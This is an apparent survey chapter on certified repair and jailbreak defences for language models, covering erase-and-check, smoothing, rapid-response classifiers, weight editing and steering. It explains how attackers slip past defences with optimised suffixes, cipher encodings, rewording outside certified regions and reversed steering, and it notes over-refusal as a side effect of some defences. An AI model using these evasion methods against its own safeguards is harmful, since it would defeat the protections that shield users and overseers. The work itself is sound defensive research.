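| Verifier | 20 dimensions | 80 | 120 | 160 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loosest limits (IBP) | 49 | 22 | 6 | 0 |
| Tighter (CROWN-Forward) | 50 | 48 | 45 | 34 |
| Tightest (auto-LiRPA) | 50 | 49 | 48 | 41 |

Several parts of a transformer make the limits looser still. An attention head, for example, takes a weighted average over positions in the text, with weights that always add up to 1. Suppose a head averages two positions that both hold the value 3, and each weight could be anything from 0.2 to 0.8. The real output is always 3, but a verifier that treats the two weights separately would allow anything from 1.2 to 4.8. Better verifiers track some of these relationships between values, but tracking all of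 them through dozens of layers is hard.

Normalisation divides each number by a measure of how spread out the hidden state is. If the number lies between 1 and 2, and the verifier can only narrow the spread to between 0.1 and 2, the result could be anything from 0.5 to 20. Many transformers also replace ReLU with a smooth curve such as GELU. A smooth curve has no straight pieces, so the corner method doesn't work, and the verifier has to fit lines above and below the curve. Ma and colleagues repaired networks that use GELU, but only on listed images.

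An exact verifier avoids loose limits but can take far too long. Ma and colleagues note that exact verification of neural networks is NP-hard, so no known algorithm is fast on every case, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. They report that, in practice, exact verifiers can handle networks of up to hundreds of neurons, while verifiers that accept loose limits can handle up to about 100,000. If a language model has a maximum prompt length, running every prompt would in principle give an exact answer, but without a maximum this would never finish.

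### When the conditions conflict

A larger specification can also be impossible to satisfy, however much computing power is available. Tao and colleagues give a small example with one input and three conditions:

- the output at 2.5 is at most 0.4
- the output at 3 is at least 0.5
- the output at 3.5 is at most 0.5

If all three points lie on one straight piece, the output at 3 is the average of the other two outputs, so it can't exceed 0.45. The decoupled network keeps the pieces fixed, so it has no solution here. Tao and colleagues' method can find one by putting a bend between the points.

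The same problem appears in real networks as the repair set grows. Sotoudeh and Thakur could repair 400 misclassified photographs by changing any one of ten layers in an image classifier with 727,626 weights. With 752 photographs, only seven of those layers worked. The solver proved that two of the remaining layers had no solution, and it ran out of time on the third.

Regions conflict sooner because each one adds so many conditions. The next table shows how many repairs out of 20 succeeded in Ma and colleagues' tests of the 2023 method on colour photographs.

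| Regions repaired together | 5 dimensions | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| 5 | 20 | 20 | 15 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 20 | 19 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

ProRepair succeeded in all 20 attempts at each of these settings and lost almost no accuracy. Many of the failures therefore came from the older method rather than the specification. That method requires each ReLU to behave the same way across a whole region, which rules out many good repairs.

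Even when a solution exists, the repaired model may lose much of its general ability. Ma and colleagues tested three methods on a traffic-sign classifier with a backdoor, using a specification that listed 50 images containing the trigger. All three methods corrected all 50 images, but accuracy on normal signs fell from 97.6% to 8.4% with the decoupled network and 5.4% with the 2023 method. With ProRepair, it fell only to 96.7%. Ma and colleagues ran the older methods themselves, and those methods did much better on some other networks. Still, a repair can have a valid certificate for 50 images and leave the classifier wrong on more than 90% of normal signs.

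The results for vision transformers are more encouraging. When Nawas and colleagues increased the repair set for ViT-L/32 from 2,000 to 10,000 images, the loss of accuracy on ordinary images rose only from 0.01 to 0.02 percentage points. The loss was much larger, about 11 points for 2,000 images, when they repaired the last layer of an older type of image classifier, and they leave the reason for the difference to future work. Language models are transformers too, so they might also lose little accuracy with large repair sets, but nobody in this line of work has tested sets of that size on generated text.

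Some conflicts come from the task itself, and no method can remove them. "How do I get into my car without a key?" deserves an answer, while "How do I get into her car without a key?" may deserve a refusal. The two prompts differ by one word. If a specification requires a refusal throughout a region large enough to include both, the model must refuse both. To avoid this, somebody has to draw the region's boundary between these two prompts and between every other pair like them.

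### The gap in size

The table sets networks for which these methods have certified regions beside much larger ones for which they have certified only lists.

| Work | Network | Weights | What the proof covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sotoudeh and Thakur | digit classifier | 88,010 | 100 lines |
| Tao and colleagues | aircraft network | 13,350 | the whole valid input space, in 5 dimensions |
| Ma and colleagues | digit classifier | about 90,000 | tiny regions in 784 dimensions |
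| Tao and colleagues | digit classifier | 150,210 | five regions of blended images, with seven corners each |
| Tao and colleagues | VGG19 image classifier | 143.7 million | 50 listed images |
| Nawas and colleagues | ViT-L/32 vision transformer | about 300 million | 10,000 listed images |

The largest language models that Hsu and colleagues repaired in *FORGE* have about three billion weights, about 20,000 times as many as the largest digit classifier in the table. Leading commercial models are much larger. The proofs for the repaired three-billion-weight models cover listed positions in listed replies.

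Even GPT-2, released in 2019, is probably too big for a useful proof about regions of prompts. Its smallest version has 12 blocks with 3,072 neurons each, all of which run for every token. For a 20-token prompt, a verifier would have to bound 737,280 neuron outputs, not counting attention or normalisation. That is about seven times the practical limit that Ma and colleagues give. The largest transformer on which Uddin and colleagues certified a removal had only two blocks.

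## Can an attacker simply move outside the certified region?

Most of the certificates described so far cover a list of prompts, or a region so small that it contains no other text. An attacker who finds one prompt blocked can type a different one. This leads to an objection with four premises and a conclusion:

1. A certificate covers a stated region of inputs.
2. The attacker chooses the input, and can choose it after the developer has released the repair.
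3. Some harmful requests lie outside the region.
4. The certificate guarantees nothing about those requests.
5. So the attacker can still get the harmful behaviour.

Premises 1 and 4 are true by definition. Anyone replying to the argument therefore has to dispute either that the attacker can freely choose the input (premise 2) or that harmful requests exist outside the region (premise 3).

The objection also depends on the unstated assumption that the repaired model still answers at least one harmful request outside the certified region. Such requests may still fail, because a repair can fix inputs that nobody listed, as WARP's repairs did for many altered texts.

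### The precedent from image classifiers

Researchers first encountered this problem with image classifiers. A typical certificate covers a "ball" around a picture, which is every version in which no pixel changes by more than a fixed amount. *ADVREPAIR* (Chi, Ma and colleagues, 2024) repairs a classifier by adding a small extra network, called a patch, for each picture that an attacker has altered. It trains the patch until a verifier proves that the label is correct throughout the ball. A fixed check on the input switches the patch on whenever the input falls inside the ball.

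A picture can lie far outside the certified region and still look almost the same as the original. Suppose the region allows each pixel to change by 2 brightness levels out of 255. Brightening the whole picture by 10 levels changes every pixel by five times that limit. Sliding the picture sideways by one pixel can change a pixel at a sharp black-and-white edge by all 255 levels. The proof doesn't cover either change, though a person would hardly notice them. Sotoudeh and Thakur could prove something about fog, and Tao and colleagues about rotated digits, only because they wrote specifications for those particular changes.

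For pictures outside every ball, Chi and colleagues choose a patch by a rule of thumb, such as going by the classifier's current label. This may well help, but it is unproven.

Small balls made some sense for pictures, where an attacker often wants a change that nobody will notice. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* that someone jailbreaking a language model doesn't need to hide the change. The attacker can add a string of gibberish longer than the request itself.

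### Erase-and-check

Kumar and colleagues also developed erase-and-check, probably the closest thing to a certified jailbreak defence. It puts a filter in front of the model and leaves the weights unchanged.

Many automated attacks add a string of odd tokens to a harmful request, optimised to get past the model's defences. Suppose someone asks how to pick a neighbour's lock and adds three such tokens. The erase-and-check defence runs a harm filter on the full prompt, then on the prompt without its last token, then without its last two, and so on up to a chosen limit. After three erasures, only the original request remains. If the filter flags any version, the system rejects the prompt.

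If the filter flags a request without a suffix, the system is guaranteed to reject that request with any suffix up to the limit, whatever method produced the suffix. Kumar and colleagues can therefore measure certified accuracy by testing the filter on plain harmful requests, without running any attacks. A version that used Llama 2 as the filter caught 92% of 520 requests. A version that used DistilBERT, trained for the purpose, caught all 120 in its test set. Without the erasing step, an optimised 12-token suffix got harmful requests past the DistilBERT filter every time.

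More checks create more chances of a false alarm, but with up to 20 erasures the two versions of the filter still accepted 97% and 98% of safe prompts. The number of checks grows much faster if the attacker may add tokens elsewhere. The table shows how many versions of a 30-token prompt the filter has to check.

| Where the attacker adds tokens | Most added tokens covered | Versions to check |
|---|---|---|
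| At the end | 20 | 21 |
| In one block, anywhere | 20 | 411 |
| Scattered anywhere | 6 | 768,212 |

In tests on safe prompts, the DistilBERT version averaged 0.3 seconds per prompt for one block of up to 20 tokens and 28 seconds for six scattered tokens.

The proof applies only if the prompt contains the original request word for word. If the attacker replaces "pick the lock" with "open the door without a key", erasing parts of the prompt can't recover the original wording. The new wording gets its own guarantee if the filter flags it, so the attacker needs a wording that the filter misses. The certificate doesn't limit how many of those exist. The Llama 2 filter missed 8% of undisguised harmful requests.

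The guarantee can also cover harmless prompts. If a user asks how burglars pick locks and adds "so that I can choose a better one", the system may erase that explanation and reject the prompt.

### Smoothing the prompt

Randomised smoothing runs a model on many randomly altered copies of an input and combines the results, usually by a vote. For pictures, the alteration is random noise added to the pixels. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) extends the certificates this method provides to models that read both pictures and text, but describes choosing suitable noise for text prompts as an open problem.

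*SmoothLLM* (2023) alters random characters. Its certificate assumes an attack string always stops working once at least k of its characters have changed. Optimised strings are fragile. According to *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), inserting characters or overwriting a stretch of the string reduced attack success to below 1% when the changes affected 10% of its characters.

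An attack with a success rate below 1% can still succeed. In *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025) found that the success rate falls gradually as more characters change and doesn't drop to zero. They replace the assumption that the attack never works after k changes with a weaker one, that it works at most some small share of the time. In their example, a company accepts a share of 5%. Their measurements on Llama 2 give a success rate of about 0.292 × e^(−0.376k) + 0.013 after k changes, which falls below 5% at k = 6.

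If a prompt has 240 characters, 100 of them in the attack string, and the defence changes 24 characters at random in each copy, at least six of the changes land in the attack string about 98% of the time. Each copy is then safe with a probability of at least 0.98 × 0.95, or about 93%. With ten copies, the formula gives a probability above 99.99% that the vote is correct.

That last step is weak because the formula is valid only if the 5% limit holds for each attack string, and the measured 5% is an average over many strings. If one string in 20 survives every alteration and the others never do, the average is still 5%, but that one string beats the defence every time, however many copies the defence makes. An attacker who can try different strings will look for that one.

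Kumarappan and Mehrotra also assume that the attacker doesn't adapt the string to the random changes. They tested only two models, each with seven billion weights, and left changes of meaning to future work. Rewording is a serious problem for this defence because a plain-English request usually stays readable when a tenth of its characters are wrong, so every copy still contains the request and the vote doesn't help.

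### A radius measured in words

Other smoothing defences work on whole tokens, so they can be certified without assuming anything about how fragile the attack is. The defence by Cheng and colleagues, mentioned earlier, hides a random selection of the user's tokens in each copy of the prompt and takes a vote. They report that it withstands an average of 14.6 changed tokens when each copy keeps 70% of the tokens.

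The paper's proof doesn't support that figure. If the attacker changes one token, 70% of the copies include it, and in the worst case they all vote the wrong way and the vote is lost. The proof correctly requires the winning side's lead to exceed 2 − 2ρ, where ρ is the share of copies that contain no changed token. Here ρ is 0.3, so the lead would have to exceed 1.4, which is impossible because a lead can't be more than 1. The theorem only requires the lead to exceed 1 − 2ρ, which doesn't follow from the proof.

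The next table compares the reported median radius with the largest radius the proof allows if every vote on the original prompt is correct. The last column shows the model's accuracy on MMLU, a general knowledge test.

| Share of tokens kept | Reported radius | Largest radius the proof allows | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28 | 6 | 34.2% |
| 20% | 24 | 3 | 48.6% |
| 30% | 21 | 1 | 56.1% |
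| 50% | 15 | 0 | 65.8% |
| 70% | 8 | 0 | 67.9% |

The low attack success rates that Cheng and colleagues measured may still be accurate, but they are test results. At the settings where the model stays useful, the defence is not certified against a change of even one token.

In *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) obtain a small but valid radius by smoothing a harm detector rather than the model itself. In one version, they mask each token with 10% probability. If an attacker has changed two tokens, both are masked in 1% of the masked copies of the input, and in those copies the detector receives the same text as it would have without the attack. In the worst case, the detector scores 0 on all the other copies, so the guaranteed minimum for its average score is at most 0.01.

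That is enough if the system raises the alarm at a very low score. Chen and colleagues set the threshold at 0.000046, or about one alarm in 22,000 copies. The guaranteed score can be as high as 0.0001 with four changed tokens, which is above the threshold, but is at most 0.00001 with five, so no prompt can have a radius above four. At a more usual threshold of 0.5, even one changed token is too many, and Chen and colleagues found that the average radius fell to zero.

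With GPT-4o as the detector, the average certified radius was about two changed tokens. In a separate test, the certificate covered only the part of the prompt where an attacker might add a suffix, and the average radius for Llama-3-8B was 6.4 tokens. Neither result covers inserted or deleted tokens, which shift the rest of the text. Certification also required a million altered copies of each prompt.

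The radius can't usefully be much larger than two tokens. Chen and colleagues estimated how many tokens one could change in each harmful request before it might stop being harmful, and the average limit was just over two. Beyond that limit, the region starts to include innocent requests.

Rewording, on the other hand, can change every token and keep the meaning. Changing one word of "How do I get into her car without a key?" makes it a reasonable question, as discussed in the previous section, so a radius of one word is too wide. But a radius of ten words doesn't cover "Best way to open a locked vehicle that belongs to somebody else", which is the same request. A certificate that counts changed words therefore cannot separate the harmful questions from the reasonable one. Chen and colleagues conclude that future methods may have to measure distance by meaning.

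Two related methods don't solve this problem. *Certifying Language Model Robustness with Fuzzed Randomized Smoothing* (2025) uses smoothing to defend against backdoors, and its guarantee also ends at a fixed radius. *Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models* (2025) adds noise to the token vectors and reports that attacks succeeded less often in tests.

### Do failures remain outside the region?

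The objection depends on at least one uncovered request still working. *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (2023) supports this theoretically. It proves, within its own framework, that for any behaviour a model has a nonzero chance of showing, some prompt can bring it out, and that the chance of success rises with the prompt's length. Training that makes a behaviour rarer without removing it is therefore not safe against attackers.

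In a simplified example of how this can happen, a model's text is a mixture of two styles, one careful and one harmful, and the odds start at a million to one in favour of the careful style. The attacker fills the prompt with sentences that are each twice as likely in the harmful style, and the model halves those odds after each one.

| Sentences in the prompt | Odds |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000 to 1 for the careful style |
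| 10 | about 1,000 to 1 for the careful style |
| 20 | about even |
| 30 | about 1,000 to 1 for the harmful style |

If a patch makes the harmful style's starting probability a million times smaller, the attacker needs only about 20 more sentences to make up for it. No prompt would work if that probability were exactly zero.

This argument assumes that the harmful behaviour exists as a coherent style that a prompt can favour, and that the model keeps adjusting the odds as the evidence builds up. Either assumption could fail for a real model. Training could teach it to refuse after any amount of harmful text, and a limit of ten sentences per prompt would stop the attack in the example. The theorem also shows only that a successful prompt exists, not that anyone can find it.

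Softmax gives every token some probability, so no change to the weights can make a behaviour impossible when the model samples. But the leftover probability may just be noise rather than a style that an attacker can amplify.

*Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable* (Chen, Liu and Cao, 2026) studies "refusal-escape directions", which are small shifts of the input that make a model less likely to refuse without changing its internal estimate of how harmful the request is. Suppose the input is two numbers, (a, b), where the model treats a as the harmfulness of the request and b has nothing to do with harm. The model refuses whenever 3a + b is above zero, so it refuses at (1, 0), where the sum is 3. If an attacker lowers b to −4, the sum falls to −1 and the model answers, although a is still 1.

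If refusal depended only on a, no such direction would exist. Chen, Liu and Cao trace these directions to several parts of a standard language model, including the normalisation steps and the final layers. The attention heads and neurons could remove them only by cancelling the contributions of the other parts while still supporting ordinary answers. The proof treats the input as continuous and assumes that harmfulness depends on a limited set of directions at each point. Finding a direction therefore doesn't by itself give an attacker a prompt to type. But their experiments suggest that adding tokens can expose more of these directions, which is consistent with the success of attacks that append text.

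In practice, too, most of the fixed defences that Chen, Wei and colleagues tested gave almost no protection against an attacker who knew how the defences worked.

### Other patches have no boundary to move outside

An attacker can also reword a request to get around fine-tuning, model editing or steering. These methods have no certified region, so their developers don't know where the protection ends. This reply doesn't refute any of the objection's premises, but it shows that the objection is no reason to prefer these methods to guaranteed repair.

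A known boundary can be useful because a developer can send inputs from outside the region to a human reviewer or decline to process them. Chi and colleagues' repaired classifier already includes the necessary check for whether an input lies in a certified ball. But attackers can use the boundary too, for example by adding 21 tokens when they know that a defence covers 20.

### Making the attack more expensive

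Finding a working prompt takes effort, which Premise 2 leaves out. A certificate can rule out the attacks that take the least effort. Before erase-and-check, a program could find a 12-token suffix that fooled the filter. With erase-and-check, no suffix within the certified length works if the filter flags the request on its own, so running the program for longer doesn't help. The attacker has to find a longer suffix or reword the request.

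The number of extra checks needed to raise the limit depends on the type of attack. For suffixes, the developer can raise it from 20 tokens to 40 by running 20 more checks. For scattered tokens, the attacker has the advantage. Raising the limit from six to seven in a 30-token prompt increases the number of checks from about 770,000 to 2.8 million, while the attacker has to add only one token.

The extra effort required of attackers also protects less if they can share what they find. Kumar and colleagues note that a single optimised string can work for several requests and several models. One person might spend a month finding a prompt that others can copy in seconds. The developer can repair the model's response to that exact prompt once it becomes public, so repairing quickly has some value, but the next variation may need another repair.

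### Regions of hidden states

A single region might cover the hidden states produced by many wordings of the same request, which would weaken premise 3. The output layer receives only the hidden state, so if 500 wordings lead to nearly the same hidden state, one condition can cover them all.

These regions can also be very large. In the two-number repair worked by hand earlier, the safe token scores higher than the harmful one for every hidden state (a, b) in which 0.24b is greater than 0.38a, which is half of all possible hidden states. The region extends without limit, and its exact boundary is known.

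As the previous section explained, it is hard to show which prompts land inside the region. If the developer runs a prompt to find out, the model's choice of token already gives the answer. Verifiers can't yet determine whether prompts that nobody has run land inside it.

A developer could still collect 1,000 new wordings and find that 990 fall in the region. That would be good evidence that the repair generalises, but it would be test evidence rather than a guarantee. An attacker would look for wordings like the other ten, and the work on refusal-escape directions suggests that inputs near a harmful request can cross the boundary without the model representing them as less harmful.

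### Growing the region round by round

Counterexample-guided repair offers a systematic way to cover more inputs. The developer chooses a region and repeats three steps:

1. Repair the model on the current list of faulty inputs.
2. Search the region for an input on which the repaired model still fails.
3. If the search finds one, add it to the list and start again. If a verifier proves that none exists, stop.

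After a success, the developer can choose a larger region and continue. ProRepair, described in the previous section, and the method by Chi and colleagues work similarly. Their program returns a network without a guarantee if it reaches its maximum number of rounds.

Without such a limit, the loop may never finish. For example, a model might have one adjustable number, t, and refuse every input up to t. The specification requires it to refuse every input from 0 to 1, and t starts at 0. If the verifier always returns the failure halfway between t and 1, it first returns 0.5, and the smallest repair raises t to 0.5. The verifier then returns 0.75, 0.875 and so on. Every repair succeeds, but t never reaches 1, so the loop runs forever.

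Either of two changes fixes this example. If the verifier returns the worst failure, it returns 1 and the loop ends after one repair. If each repair must overshoot the failure by a margin of 0.01, t passes 1 after six repairs. Neither change guarantees success for networks in general, because the conditions may conflict or the verifier may be unable to determine whether any failure remains.

With a fixed maximum prompt length and greedy decoding, the loop must end eventually. There are finitely many prompts, and each round either adds a new one to the list or ends the loop because no repair satisfies the whole list. But there are far too many prompts for this guarantee to help in practice.

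The bigger difficulty for language models is the search step. A verifier can prove that no failure remains in an aircraft network, but the developer of a language model would normally have to search with jailbreak attempts. When those attempts stop finding failures, the loop ends without a proof, and the certificate covers only the prompts on the list. The repairs might make the model considerably harder to attack, but an attacker can continue the search with a better method.

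### Guarantees for a distribution of prompts

A statistical certificate is meant to show that failures are rare among the prompts a model is likely to receive. Suppose a developer draws 3,000 prompts at random from real traffic, runs the repaired model on each and finds no failures. The developer can then be 95% confident that the failure rate on that traffic is below about 0.1%. This bound does not depend on the size of the model or the number of possible prompts.

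Kumar and colleagues prove a stronger guarantee, which holds for any distribution of harmful requests. Erase-and-check detects attacked requests at least as often as its filter detects the same requests without a suffix, even if an attacker picks the worst suffix within the limit for each request. Their DistilBERT filter detected all 120 harmful requests in a test. If those were a random sample, we can be 95% confident that the filter detects at least 97.5% of harmful requests from the same source, and that erase-and-check detects at least 97.5% of them under such attacks.

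The attacker can choose the suffix freely under this guarantee, but the request itself has to come from the distribution. Requests written in a rare dialect or a home-made code come from a different distribution, so the guarantee does not cover them.

A simple failure rate has the same limit. If a model fails on one prompt in 10,000, an attacker who knows one of the failing prompts can send it every time. Statistical guarantees therefore avoid premise 2 only where nobody chooses inputs to cause a failure.

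### When the objection succeeds

The objection is decisive for a public chatbot that must never help anyone build a weapon. The attacker is determined, can write anything and needs to succeed only once. The harm has no exact definition, so nobody can specify a region that includes every harmful request. A certificate can still rule out particular attacks, but the developer can't honestly say the failure is fixed.

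The ability to move outside the certified region matters less when attackers are casual. Many people who misuse a model may only paste in a published jailbreak. A repair for that exact prompt stops exact copies, and erase-and-check also stops copies with a few extra tokens at the end, provided that its filter flags the published prompt. People willing to experiment will still get through.

Premise 2 usually doesn't hold for accidental failures. If a customer-service model sometimes insults people who mention their age, the customers aren't trying to provoke the insults. The developer can repair the reported cases and use a random sample of conversations to bound how often the problem still occurs. The sample has to be recent, since customers may start asking about different things.

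Premise 3 fails when the system accepts only a small, closed set of inputs. For example, if customers at a pharmacy terminal choose one of 300 medicines and one of 20 questions, there are 6,000 possible prompts, and under greedy decoding the developer can run every one of them on the repaired model. If the terminal rejects everything else, an attacker can't submit a prompt outside the certified region. Adding a box for "any other details" would bring the objection back, because customers could then type prompts that the developer never checked.

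## Do guaranteed repairs work better than fine-tuning, model editing and steering?

Guaranteed repair is proven to work only on the inputs its specification covers. On other inputs, only testing can show whether it works better than fine-tuning, model editing or steering. Those methods come without a proof, but some of them have stopped a wide range of jailbreaks. The direct comparisons on language models come from the Taipei group that developed *WARP* and *FORGE*, which tested mislabelled texts and toxic continuations, not jailbreaks.

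### Fine-tuning a model or its filter

Safety fine-tuning trains the model further on examples of how it should respond. A typical example pairs a harmful request with a refusal, and training adjusts the weights to make that refusal more likely. Nobody has to define harm exactly, because people or another model write the example replies. A version called LoRA uses fewer computing resources. It freezes the original weights and trains a small correction built from a few patterns, and the number of patterns is called its rank.

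Results on a fixed set of attacks can greatly overstate how well a method protects a model. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of representation rerouting, a fine-tuning method that disrupts the internal states behind harmful replies. It did well in tests, but attackers publicly broke it within hours of its release.

Peng and colleagues therefore assume that some jailbreaks will succeed and try to block each new kind quickly. Suppose a user gets a harmful answer by writing the request in a Caesar cipher, which shifts every letter along the alphabet. The developer then takes three steps:

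1. Ask a language model to write similar attacks for other harmful requests, making up to 1,000 attempts.
2. Mix these attacks with ordinary questions from real users.
3. Fine-tune a classifier on the mixture, and use it to screen prompts before they reach the main model.

Peng and colleagues tested this against six kinds of jailbreak on GPT-4o, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. After the classifier had learned from one example of each kind, attack success fell by 99.6% on new attacks of the same kinds. It fell by 93.6% on altered versions, such as attacks using Morse code instead of the Caesar cipher. These are relative reductions, so a 93.6% cut would bring a success rate of 50% down to 3.2%. Refusals of ordinary questions rose only slightly.

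Average attack success was 12% when the classifier trained only on repeated copies of the observed jailbreaks, and about 1.3% when it trained on attacks generated in 1,000 attempts per kind. Peng and colleagues also tested filters that search for text patterns, which worked well on familiar attacks but lost much more of their effect than the classifier did on altered versions. A guaranteed repair of one exact prompt could easily have the same weakness.

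Like guaranteed repair, rapid response starts from a reported failure, but it targets the attacks most likely to come next. It changes only the filter, so the size of the main model hardly matters. However, anyone who downloads the main model can leave out the filter, whereas a repair to the weights is included in the download.

The method also relies on somebody noticing the first successful attack. Peng and colleagues assume the developer can recognise jailbroken replies afterwards, and they warn that rapid response may be inadequate when a single reply could cause serious harm. They also fixed the altered attacks in advance, and they acknowledge that attackers who know how the system adapts may find ways around it.

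### A patch with conflicting test results

Without a proof, it can be hard to tell whether a patch has worked. In *Layer-Level Self-Exposure and Patch*, Ouyang, Gu and colleagues (2025) looked for the layers of a model that most favour words such as "Sure" after a harmful request. They trained those layers to be more harmful, used the modified model to generate varied harmful replies, and then trained the original model to unlearn them. An extra training term kept the model's replies to harmless prompts close to its original ones.

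The table gives the results for Mistral-7B. A language model scored the replies for harmfulness, and higher scores are worse.

| Test | Attack success before | After | Harmfulness before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain requests (AdvBench) | 5.8% | 7.7% | 3.14 | 2.43 |
| Plain requests (HEx-PHI) | 17.2% | 23.8% | 3.00 | 2.59 |
| Optimised strings (GCG) | 41.4% | 58.7% | 3.88 | 3.22 |
| Automatic rewriting (PAIR) | 62.5% | 75.0% | 4.42 | 3.65 |
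| DeepInception | 100% | 98.0% | 4.22 | 4.26 |

Attack success rose in four of the five tests, while the harmfulness score fell in the same four. A developer would therefore release the patch if they looked only at harmfulness, but reject it if they looked only at attack success. General helpfulness barely changed, from 4.54 to 4.53 out of 5.

A certificate avoids this ambiguity because its condition is exact, though the developer can still choose the wrong condition.

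It is easy to lower the success rate of attacks if the model stops giving useful answers. The same experiments include an extreme case, a rival defence that makes the model examine its own output for harm. On Llama 2, it cut the success rate of rewritten attacks from 38.6% to 2.3%, but the average score for general helpfulness fell from 4.44 to 1.69.

### Editing weights to block jailbreaks

Model editing calculates a weight change directly, without many rounds of training. Researchers developed it to correct facts, and Wang, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *DELMAN*, adapted it to connect harmful words with refusals. For a request about building a bomb, it works roughly like this:

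1. GPT-4 picks out the harmful word, "bomb", and writes five sentences that contain it.
2. The program runs the sentences through the model and averages the internal vector at the word "bomb". This average is the key.
3. It searches for an output vector, the value, that makes the model reply "I'm sorry, I can't assist with that." A penalty discourages changes to the model's answer to "What is bomb?"
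4. A formula computes a change to the weights in two layers that moves the output for the key towards the chosen value.

DELMAN resembles guaranteed repair, since both solve for a weight change that meets stated targets while disturbing other behaviour as little as possible. But its formula doesn't hit the targets exactly. For a single key and a single layer, it moves the output s/(1 + s) of the way to the target, where s is larger for keys that are unusual compared with keys from Wikipedia text. If s is 4, the output moves 80% of the way. Even an exact match at that layer wouldn't prove anything about the model's reply, because many more layers follow.

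In tests, however, the edit worked well. Wang and colleagues edited the models using 200 harmful requests, then tested them with three kinds of jailbreak on four collections of requests, three of which they hadn't used for editing. The table gives average attack success and the score on MT-Bench, a test of general conversation marked out of 10.

| Defence | Vicuna-7B: attacks | MT-Bench | Llama2-7B: attacks | MT-Bench |
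|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.1% | 6.77 | 23.2% | 6.89 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 23.2% | 5.64 | 8.6% | 6.90 |
| SafeDecoding | 10.7% | 6.61 | 1.2% | 6.17 |
| LED | 8.8% | 3.70 | 2.6% | 5.80 |
| DELMAN | 6.7% | 6.84 | 0.1% | 6.31 |

SafeDecoding adjusts token probabilities as the model generates text, and LED fine-tunes selected layers. The LoRA fine-tuning used the same 200 requests as DELMAN, each paired with a safe reply from GPT-4. DELMAN stopped more attacks than the other methods on both models. It lowered Llama2-7B's MT-Bench score by more than half a point, while LoRA did not lower it.

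The edit also worked against kinds of harm it hadn't targeted. For example, an edit about chemical and biological weapons often made attacks that asked for misinformation less successful. Wang and colleagues found that the keys for different kinds of harm overlap heavily inside the model, which would explain this.

That overlap could also make the model refuse harmless requests, which is called over-refusal. The penalty in step 3 protects only one simple question per word, and MT-Bench contains mostly ordinary conversation, so neither would reveal that the model might refuse to explain how bomb disposal teams work, for example. Wang and colleagues also leave for later work models with around 70 billion weights, specialised models and the long-term stability of repeated edits.

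### Steering towards refusal

Steering leaves the weights alone and changes the model's internal vectors while it runs. *Jailbreak Antidote* (Shen, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) collects hidden states from harmful and harmless prompts and finds the direction in which they vary most. It keeps about 5% of the entries, those that contribute most to this direction, and adds a multiple of them to the hidden state at the end of each prompt.

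Suppose the model scores prompts from −2 (plainly harmless) to 2 (plainly harmful) and refuses anything above 1. A disguised harmful request scores 0.5, so the model answers it. If the developer adds 0.8 to every score, the disguised request rises to 1.3 and the model refuses it. But a harmless question about how burglars defeat alarms might rise from 0.3 to 1.1, and the model would refuse that too. Adding a larger number stops more attacks but also causes the model to refuse more harmless questions.

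Shen and colleagues tested ten kinds of jailbreak on 100 harmful requests. They measured usefulness by how often a judge preferred the steered model's answers to the original model's on ordinary tasks, so 50% means no difference.

| Model | Attack success before | After | Preference for the steered model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 46.8% | 20.4% | 52.2% |
| Qwen-2-7B | 44.7% | 4.5% | 51.6% |
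| Llama-3-8B | 31.1% | 0.6% | 53.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.9% | 22.0% | 51.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 45.5% | 21.9% | 47.4% |
| Llama-3-70B | 38.6% | 0% | 53.5% |
| Qwen-2-72B | 37.3% | 6.1% | 52.8% |

These are strong results on models more than 20 times as large as any in *FORGE*, and steering adds almost no running time. But the results vary a lot between models, even between Llama-3-8B and its close successor. One possible reason is that the search for the direction doesn't use the labels "harmful" and "harmless". If the prompts differ more in some other way, such as length or style, the method will find that difference instead.

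Steering also did better than two forms of safety fine-tuning in this test. On Llama-3-8B, representation rerouting reduced attack success from 31.1% to 23.0%, while steering reduced it to 0.6%. On Gemma-2-9B, Qi and colleagues' deeper safety training reduced attack success from 45.5% to 35.8%, steering reduced it to 21.9%, and the two together to 16.4%.

Steering is also easy to reverse. Shen and colleagues found that steering a model in the opposite direction makes it less safe than it was originally, so anyone who controls the strength setting can use the method as an attack.

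### Steering with guarantees

Some kinds of steering allow a proof, though usually about the hidden state rather than the text. For example, a developer can train a linear test that scores each hidden state for harmfulness, then require every score to be at most 1. Suppose the hidden state has two numbers, and the score is 0.6 times the first plus 0.8 times the second. The hidden state (1, 2) scores 2.2, which is 1.2 too high. The smallest correction subtracts 1.2 × (0.6, 0.8), giving (0.28, 1.04), which scores exactly 1.

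If the system applies this correction at every token, no prompt can produce a higher score at that layer, even under sampling. In that respect, the guarantee is broader than any certificate in *FORGE*. However, it ensures only a low score on the linear test. The text could still be harmful if the test misses some kinds of harm, or if later layers pick up information that a linear test can't detect, as Avitan and colleagues found after concept erasure.

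The developer could control the text more directly by correcting the last hidden state. If the test measures how far a harmful token's logit exceeds a safe token's, keeping the score below zero ensures that the safe token always ranks higher. But the correction would also apply to harmless prompts, so it amounts to the single-token ban described earlier.

Null-space steering instead guarantees that the hidden states of harmless prompts stay unchanged. Suppose the hidden states of all the harmless prompts in a sample are pairs whose second number is zero, such as (3, 0), (5, 0) and (−2, 0). The developer multiplies a fixed shift by each hidden state's second number and adds the result to that state. The harmless prompts then get no shift, while a harmful prompt at (3, 2) gets twice the fixed shift.

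This protection is exact for any prompt whose second number is zero, including prompts outside the sample. Real harmless prompts use nearly every direction at least slightly, so developers have to treat the least-used directions as empty, which makes the protection approximate. It also covers only preservation, so developers still have to test whether the shift makes the model refuse harmful prompts.

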